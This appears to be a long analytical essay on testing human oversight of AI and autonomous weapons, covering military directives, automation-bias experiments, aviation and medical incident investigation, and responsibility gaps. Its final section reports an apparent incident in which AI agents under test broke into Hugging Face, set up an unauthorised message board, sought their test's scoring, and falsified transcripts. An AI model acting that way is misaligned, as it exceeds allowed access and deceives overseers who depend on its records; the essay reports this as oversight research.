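A pilot in command can refuse to take off, and an airline flight can't lawfully leave without the pilot's signature. Companies could adopt a similar requirement for AI: "The system shall not deploy any version that the accountable officer has refused." In a test, the officer refuses 20 releases, and colleagues with the highest access rights try to deploy them. If any attempt succeeds, the officer lacks the control the role implies. Auditors can also check whether the officer accepted the role in writing, is allowed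 to see the logs and test reports, and has ever refused a release. The absence of refusals is weak evidence by itself, because all the releases may have been good.

The HALO Act would require its designated commander to "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" as well as to be accountable, so naming a person would not be enough. The highest-ranking officer in the chain would easily pass a test of the power to refuse, since nobody below could overrule the decision. But that officer could pass without having seen a single target, so the test would not show whether someone with the authority to exercise judgment is able to do so.

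## Testing human judgment and control

An officer with the power to refuse an attack also needs the time, information and skill to recognise a bad one. The US Defense Department's main rule on this is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

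### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface readily, see its status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

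Developers must verify and validate the weapon and test it under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. They must also show that it is robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Later changes to the system require new tests.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

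An auditor can find the approvals and test reports, but the phrase about human judgment sets no threshold. Liang notes that it has "lacked a clear definition". The Department prefers to leave it undefined, saying that the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States added that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, and that people can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

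Suppose a base has a system that detects drones and aims a gun at them. In one mode, an officer approves each shot. In the other, the officer switches the system on for six hours, restricts it to airspace closed to civilian traffic, and watches it operate. On the American reading, both modes could involve an appropriate level of judgment. Someone who thinks a person must decide on every shot would reject the second mode, and the directive's wording would not settle the dispute.

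The UK has a similar problem. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), turns the policy's principles into duties for people who run projects. They must assess ethical risks, refer the most serious ones upwards, and plan testing for the system's whole life. Each part of the ministry also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These process controls ensure that somebody decides what human involvement is appropriate in each context, but they do not set a common standard for that decision.

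### The Senate committee's list

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Its draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase but adds capabilities that a weapon must have. The first column below follows Liang's account of the draft, and the tests are illustrations.

| Duty | Possible test | What the duty leaves open |
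|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon. | Check that the display follows every weapon in a simulated attack. | How many weapons one person may supervise |
| Operators can intervene or terminate. | Order a halt in 200 trials and time each one. | How quickly the weapon has to stop |
| Fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control. | Jam the data link and see whether an operator can take over. | How well a person has to perform by hand |
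| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data. | Compare the display with the recorded sensor data. | What counts as adequate |
| The military keeps records of target selection data and logic. | Ask an engineer to reconstruct 20 selections. | How much of a learned component's "logic" the record must show |

This improves on the directive's phrase because each duty names something a tester can try. The thresholds are still missing, and qualifications could weaken the duties further. The committee took substantial portions from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). That bill applies its design duties only "to the maximum extent practicable" and requires supervision and termination only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could then design a weapon that nobody can recall after launch and argue that termination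 was not appropriate to the design.

The committee's text had not become law by mid-November. On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on it, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. On 12 November, Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The bill will lapse, along with the HALO Act, if this Congress does not finish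 it by early January.

An older and narrower duty is in force under Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the section requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to the congressional defence committees. Each report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. Congress can therefore learn that the Pentagon has waived the review, but the law does not prevent the waiver.

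### The Department's case for speed

The Department's leadership, however, has pushed for speed. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells senior officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

One paragraph of the memorandum redefines "Responsible AI". It rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services are to permit "any lawful use". The paragraph does not mention human judgment, traceability or the other ideas in the Department's 2020 principles. Officials must also bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, so the older principles could lose force without anyone repealing them.

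The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which the Department must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the memorandum's wording appears to let the board waive it, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. If Congress enacted the committee's text, the board could not waive the duties in it, so the legal form of a requirement could matter as much as its precision.

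The case for speed is stronger than its slogans suggest. Delay can also lead to deaths if an adversary's drones get through while a better defence is awaiting certification. A two-year test programme can finish after the model it tested has become obsolete. The memorandum also calls for operators to try systems in the field and give feedback "within days not years". Trials with real users are a form of validation that developers often do too late. Each of the memorandum's leading projects also has a single accountable leader, which many AI projects lack.

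But the memorandum measures success by speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission. A rise in usage could mean that operators find a system helpful or that they have stopped questioning it. The memorandum also sets a target of putting the latest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. A trial to find out whether operators notice a new model's mistakes might take six weeks to recruit for, run and analyse, so it would not finish in time. Operators who had learned where the old model was unreliable would have to learn this again for each new one.

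Field feedback also works best for failures that people notice. An operator knows immediately that a drone got through, but may never learn that the vehicle they approved as a target belonged to a farmer. Finding such errors requires deliberate testing. The committee's draft would give this task to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang.

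### The testable parts of oversight

Human oversight involves several abilities, some of which testers can measure well. In the invented drone defence, the radar detects a drone at 3,000 metres, and the gun has to fire before the drone comes within 600 metres. The drone flies at 30 metres a second, so it covers the 2,400 metres in between in 80 seconds. The software takes 20 seconds to classify the object, which leaves the officer 60 seconds to decide. If ten drones arrive together, the officer has six seconds for each.

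| Ability | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Order a halt in 200 simulated attacks. | The gun never fires more than one second after the order. |
| Time available | Measure the time between each recommendation and the last chance to fire. | The officer has at least 20 seconds per target in attacks by up to three drones. |
| Information shown | Compare the display with the sensor record in 300 cases. | The image, classification and nearby friendly aircraft are correct every time. |
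| Detecting errors | Show 30 officers 100 recommendations each, five of them for friendly aircraft. | The officers reject at least 143 of the 150 wrong recommendations. |
| Overriding | Record every rejection in service and establish afterwards whether it was right. | Somebody investigates if officers accept more than one in 20 of the errors found. |

Operators need time to correct a system's mistakes, but they also need information from other sources. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both people aboard, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide but too little outside information to correct the mistake.

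Override rates are easy to collect, but they can easily be misread. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, an officer who rejects exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5 per cent. So does an officer who rejects 50 at random and catches only two or three of the wrong ones. A rate near zero is alarming if the system often errs, but desirable if it rarely does. The rate means little until someone has checked the decisions against the truth, which can be difficult after an attack.

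Testers who plant the errors know in advance which recommendations are wrong. Airport security services routinely use this method, projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In the trial above, one recommendation in 20 is wrong. If the rate in service is one in 1,000, the officers will probably miss a larger share of errors than the trial suggests.

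If testers planted errors at the realistic rate, each officer would have to judge about 1,000 recommendations to encounter one. Planting errors during live operations gives a better measure of how attentive people normally are. This is safe in luggage screening, where the screener is told immediately that the image was planted, but it is far too dangerous when a loaded gun is involved.

### Care and independent judgment

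None of these tests directly shows that an officer took care or reached an independent judgment. A rule that officers must look at each target for at least 20 seconds would be easy to verify, but an officer could spend that time thinking about something else.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him anonymously that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They said they did this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a log of the approvals would have shown a human decision before every strike, even when the review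 had lasted only about 20 seconds.

Testers can partly measure whether officers judge independently by changing what they see. They can ask officers to classify an object before the software's answer appears, then count how often they change their minds afterward. Or they can give two groups the same images with opposite recommendations. If nearly everyone in both groups agrees with the recommendation they were shown, the officers are adding little. Because these experiments measure groups, they can't establish whether a particular officer thought about a particular target on a given night.

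Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes effect, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Testers can try the stop button and reverse an output. They can also ask whether staff have heard of automation bias, but awareness of a bias does not necessarily reduce it. Buscemi and colleagues attached only controls to human oversight, so an assessor could accept a training certificate as evidence of all the oversight duties.

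For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each misses 20 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. If the second person copies the first, both will miss 20 per cent. Testers can plant false matches and compare the pair's results with each person's alone. If both miss well over 4 per cent in this example, their errors are not independent, although the cause could be that some faces are difficult for everybody rather than that one person copied the other.

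### How medical-device makers test users

Medical-device makers have a more developed method, because a device that works correctly can still kill a patient if a nurse misreads its screen. Under the FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), makers identify critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. They then watch representative users carry out those tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. The participants receive only the training that real users would get, with a gap before the test so that they can forget some of it.

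The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump used by both nurses and patients needs at least 30. It cites a study by Laura Faulkner, who tested 60 people on a piece of software and then drew random samples from the results. Samples of five found 86 per cent of the known problems on average, but one sample of five found only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 found 97 per cent on average and never less than 90 per cent.

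Testing with 15 people is enough to find common problems but not to prove that errors are rare. A mistake that one user in ten makes has about a 79 per cent chance of appearing among 15 participants. For a mistake that one in 100 makes, the chance is 14 per cent. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent.

The FDA therefore sets no pass rate. The maker has to investigate every error on a critical task, ask the participant what happened, and decide whether a design change would prevent the error. If three of 15 nurses silence an alarm because the button looks like the one for the next patient, the maker should move the button, since retraining the nurses is a weaker remedy. Testers of the drone defence would likewise ask each officer who approved a shot at a friendly aircraft what they had seen on the display.

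### The pilots' response on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when nobody properly tests an assumption about people. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS had no learned component and took its data from a single sensor on the side of the nose.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed the pilots would recognise the movement, counter it, and if necessary switch off the motor that moved the tail. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had allowed four seconds for this, in line with FAA guidance. The FAA certified the aircraft on that basis.

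Boeing tested the failure in a simulator, but according to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, the trials reproduced only the tail's movement and not the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real failure, that fault would also make the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. The test pilots therefore faced a simpler problem than the airline crews did later. Even so, the House committee found that in 2012 one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

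On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew encountered the failure. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times, but MCAS started again seconds after each correction, and their manuals did not mention MCAS. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. That crash killed 157 people.

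"The pilot shall respond within four seconds" was an assumption on which the product's safety depended, so it needed validation. In NASA's terms it is not a product requirement, because it puts a duty on a person. A better test would have used 40 ordinary airline pilots with normal training, made the sensor fail without notice, and let every alarm sound. But even if all 40 had responded in time, the failure rate among pilots could still have been as high as 7 per cent. No affordable trial of people could show that the catastrophic failure rate was as low as one in a billion flight hours.

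Boeing's remedy was to depend less on the pilots. The revised software compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Engineers can verify each of these features. Likewise, if an AI system is safe only when a supervisor catches nearly all its errors, its designers should first try to reduce the number or severity of those errors.

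### Experiments on people who check AI

Experiments suggest that many supervisors won't catch an AI system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
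|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82 per cent | 46 per cent |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so the result can't be explained by wrong suggestions being rare.

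Training in AI did not prevent a similar effect in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The researchers randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, into two groups. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73 per cent.

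Both experiments show that having a qualified person in charge did not reliably stop the errors. They do not show that the doctors would have done better alone, because both compared good advice with bad advice. The second trial is also small, and its doctors worked on written cases with no patient to examine.

Human oversight can fail to prevent discrimination as well as errors. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a fair system and others from one that discriminated. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They had full power to override the recommendations, so a test of the override function would have passed without detecting the problem.

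In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to Directive 3000.09. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse supervisors, although the participants were members of the public, not soldiers.

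Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat that better performer when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, a human check may therefore start to introduce more errors than it removes.

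Such evidence led the legal scholar Ben Green to argue in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight should not be presumed to work. Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting a system. In engineering terms, oversight would become a safety claim that needs its own validation.

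### The responsibility vacuum

All these participants had time to examine each case, but in practice AI agents can produce decisions faster than anyone can examine them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that accountability for individual decisions then breaks down even if everyone follows the procedure.

In some software companies, agents write code, automated checks run on it, and a person approves it. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both authority and capacity.

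The argument compares G, the number of decisions per hour that need approval, with H, the number a reviewer can properly understand in an hour. Romanchuk and Bondar give no figures, but as an illustration, if a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a change, H is six.

| Decisions per hour (G) | G divided by H | Time for each with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
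| 6 | 1 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 minutes | 2 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 minute | 10 |
| 300 | 50 | 12 seconds | 50 |

A reviewer who receives six changes an hour can read each one and answer for it, but a reviewer who receives 60 has one minute for each and will probably look only at whether the automated checks passed. The approval record looks the same in both cases. This is a serious problem for an auditor, because all five conditions for attribution could hold for a person who did not know what they were approving.

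According to the paper, adding automated checks can make this worse. If reading the results of 20 checks takes 40 seconds, a reviewer with one minute per change has 20 seconds left for the code. The checks show that the code passed the existing tests, but not that those tests were adequate or that the change does what anyone intended.

The paper offers a structural argument and no measurements. Its claim that a fixed number of reviewers can't keep up with an unlimited number of decisions is almost trivially true. The more interesting claim is that above some ratio of G to H, review stops working as a check altogether instead of getting gradually worse. Romanchuk and Bondar give no evidence for this threshold, and say that their argument depends only on its existence. But a reviewer with one minute per decision might still catch the crudest third of the errors. A company could settle the question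 for its own reviewers by planting errors and measuring how detection falls as the time per decision shrinks from ten minutes to one.

"Vacuum" is also too strong a word for the whole organisation. A manager with the authority to do so decided to run enough agents for 60 changes an hour and to employ one reviewer, and could have calculated that this left one minute per change. The paper's conditions exclude this manager because, under them, responsibility attaches only to individual approvals and nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole. The argument is therefore best read as a case against that way of assigning responsibility.

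### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

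One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A control room light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators misjudged the situation, and early accounts stressed their errors. In another case, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

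The operators in these cases made mistakes, and Elish does not claim that they were blameless. The concern is that an inquiry can stop at the last person who touched the controls. It could likewise stop at an officer who had six seconds to judge each drone and whose name is on the approval of the shot that hit a friendly aircraft.

Auditors can look for such a position before anything goes wrong by comparing an operator's formal duties with their time, information and powers. One requirement might be: "Each approver shall have at least ten minutes for every irreversible action, calculated weekly from the approval log and the staff rota." This check would expose a company that assigns one person 60 approvals an hour and would give that person a defence, although it would not prove that approvers used the ten minutes.

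### Sampling, escalation and slower systems

Romanchuk and Bondar describe three responses. An organisation can limit the number of decisions, make somebody responsible for batches or whole systems, or accept that the system acts autonomously and bear the liability itself. Sampling, escalation and slower operation are practical versions of the first two.

With sampling, the reviewer examines a random selection of decisions properly and ignores the rest. At 60 decisions an hour, an eight-hour day produces 480, of which one reviewer could study 48. If 5 per cent of all decisions are wrong, and the reviewer recognises the errors, the sample has about a 91 per cent chance of containing at least one. This is good evidence about the system as a whole, and somebody can answer for it. But any single wrong decision has a 90 per cent chance of going unexamined. Sampling therefore suits decisions that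 the company can reverse, and offers little protection against irreversible ones, such as deleting an archive or firing a missile.

Under escalation, the system handles routine cases and refers the doubtful or dangerous ones to a person. The reviewer might then see only six cases an hour, and attention is easier to maintain because a larger share of them contain errors. The weak point is the filter that selects these cases. If it refers 95 per cent of the dangerous cases and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of those, together they stop 76 per cent. Testers can measure both rates with planted cases. A learned model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will not refer that case, so the escalation rules should also depend on facts that don't come from the model, such as the number of rows an agent is about to delete.

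Some users of coding agents seem to have moved towards this arrangement on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have replaced routine approvals with closer monitoring for problems, though the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

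The simplest reply is to slow the system down. A company could cap its agents at six irreversible actions an hour for each reviewer. Or it could hold deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, which makes most mistakes reversible. The vacuum argument explicitly excludes reversible decisions. Slowing the system loses some of the benefit of automation, but for payments and deletions the loss is often small.

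Speed is harder to give up in the drone defence because the attacker sets the pace. A better radar that detected drones at 4,500 metres would give the officer 110 seconds instead of 60, or 11 seconds each for ten drones, but faster drones would cancel the gain. Against a large attack, the officer has to exercise real judgment earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system on, for how long and over what area. Testers can examine that decision too, for example by giving 30 commanders 20 scenarios each, including eight in which an ambulance helicopter is due to cross the zone, and counting how many switch the system on anyway.

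## Who examines the records: investigation and incident reporting

Suppose a commander switches on the drone defence and the gun shoots down an ambulance helicopter. The log may contain every radar reading and every order, but it serves accountability only if some forum can obtain it, read it and act on it. A court may have no power to demand a classified log. An investigator can't interpret the log without the document that explains its codes. A newspaper with a leaked copy can tell the public what happened but can't take the gun out of service.

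Civil aviation, medical devices and defence divide this work differently. The table follows international rules for aviation and American practice for the other two.

| | Civil aviation | Medical devices | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | A state authority independent of the regulator | Mainly the manufacturer, subject to FDA inspection | Usually an officer or board appointed by the armed forces |
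| What they must report | Accidents and serious incidents | Deaths and serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | Accidents above a set level of harm or cost, and suspected civilian casualties |
| When | As fast as possible | Within 30 days, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action | According to internal rules, at once in grave cases |
| Who holds the records | The investigating authority controls them during the investigation | The manufacturer and the hospital, while the FDA holds the reports | The armed forces, often under classification |
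| Publication | A final report, if possible within 12 months | Reports and recalls in public databases | Sometimes, as a summary or with redactions |
| Consequences | Safety recommendations, with any penalties decided elsewhere | Recalls, FDA enforcement and lawsuits | Discipline, courts martial, new procedures and pressure from Congress |

### Aviation's independent investigators

The aviation rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) makes preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation and states that the purpose is not to apportion blame or liability. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. Independence matters because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident, as they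 did with the 737 MAX.

The investigator in charge has "unhampered access" to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and the authority decides how far the investigation should go. The countries where companies designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, with advisers from those companies. These countries also see a draft of the report and can have comments attached if they disagree, but they can't remove a finding.

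If the final report takes longer than 12 months, the investigating authority must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident. An authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to describe what it is doing in response or explain why it won't act. An auditor can easily check whether the reply arrived in time. In Bovens's terms, the investigators can ask questions and pass judgement, but they can't fine an airline or compel anyone to follow their advice.

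Since 26 November 2026, the rules have also covered certificated drones with remote pilots. An amendment on conflicts of interest will apply from November 2028, according to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*.

### How well medical reporting captures AI failures

The FDA learns about most faulty devices from their manufacturers. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this arrangement works for AI by linking 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems.

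Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. They are not necessarily the worst products, because their makers may report more diligently than others and the database doesn't show how often people use each device.

None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 32 per cent have no date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. Some reports are also in the wrong category. Two are classified as deaths, but neither account links the death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts.

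More fundamentally, the FDA collects reports of single events, while some failures of a model are visible only across many patients. Suppose the head-scan software described earlier starts to miss ten bleeds in every 100 instead of five because a hospital has bought new scanners. Each miss looks like the expected ones, so a doctor may see no malfunction to report. Babic and colleagues found no way to report such a change through the existing system. They suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which people use the device.

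A recall is usually stronger evidence than a report, because somebody has concluded that the product needs correcting or removing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, and 43 per cent of these came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 events.

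The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. This association doesn't prove that better trials would have prevented the recalls. The number of events also overstates the number of separate faults, because one recall covering five devices counts as five events. But the study leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a dangerous fault that a company fixed quietly would not appear in it.

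Comparing recalls with reports gives some idea of what the MAUDE database misses. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled, and searched for them in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

| Where the researchers found problems with a device | Devices | Recalled |
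|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

MAUDE had a matching report for only 14 of the 43 recalled devices. The search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some matching reports. Even so, an analyst who used MAUDE alone to find dangerous AI devices would have overlooked most of the recalled ones.

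This makes low numbers hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reports of harm or malfunction for 5.2 per cent of AI devices and recalls for 5.8 per cent, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. The lower rates may mean that the AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to notice.

A high number of incident reports is also hard to interpret. A Reuters investigation, reprinted as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports about the system in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the years since. The system's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong. Without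 knowing how many operations used the system or what the software displayed during them, an outsider can't tell whether the AI made it more dangerous.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single adverse event database for all the products it regulates. It was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Manufacturers' duty to report is unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's summary. Outsiders may therefore see a cluster of reports sooner, but any dates or locations left out of the reports will still be missing.

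### Military inquiries

Armed forces usually investigate themselves. In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed they were attacking a different building. US Central Command investigated, and its redacted report, published the following April, blamed human errors made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. The military disciplined 16 people, but none faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières had asked for an independent international inquiry and did not get one.

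Investigators in an internal military inquiry can read classified records and order soldiers to attend, and they understand the weapons and procedures. But the officer who appoints them may belong to the command that made the mistake, and outsiders see only what the military releases.

Records held elsewhere can therefore be decisive. After an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon maintained for more than two weeks that it had hit a legitimate target. After *The New York Times* published evidence that included security-camera footage, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If the weapon's own log had been the only relevant record, reporters would have had nothing to compare with the official account.

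Legislators can fill part of the gap. Congressional committees can question commanders, read classified reports in closed session and withhold money. However, committees must first know that an incident took place, and few members have the time or the technical staff to interpret a targeting system's log. A committee may also be unable to tell the public what it found.

### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face incident

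No authority like aviation's investigates AI developers. The closest equivalent so far followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises.

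They relied on two sets of records, both from OpenAI. One contained over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of a single agent.

| Subject | What the records showed | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. | What agents did in the small share of activity missing from the data |
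| Models | About 95 per cent of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. | Whether other models played a minor part |
| Motive | The agents mainly seemed to want to learn how their test was scored, and joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. | How training had led to this behaviour |
| Concealment | Agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. | Whether a larger falsification had succeeded without leaving a trace |

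The investigators checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. They were less sure that nobody had changed the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July and said that by 19 July agents had enough access that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. The investigators thought such changes were unlikely to have affected their data much but couldn't rule this out.

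The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, which any flight recorder would have. They included only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators had to reconstruct the sequence, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

Reading the records was harder than obtaining them. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore assigned most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

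One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A later team could reduce this risk by using a model from another company. The team could also plant known events in a copy of the records and count how many the analysis finds.

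#### Access on the company's terms

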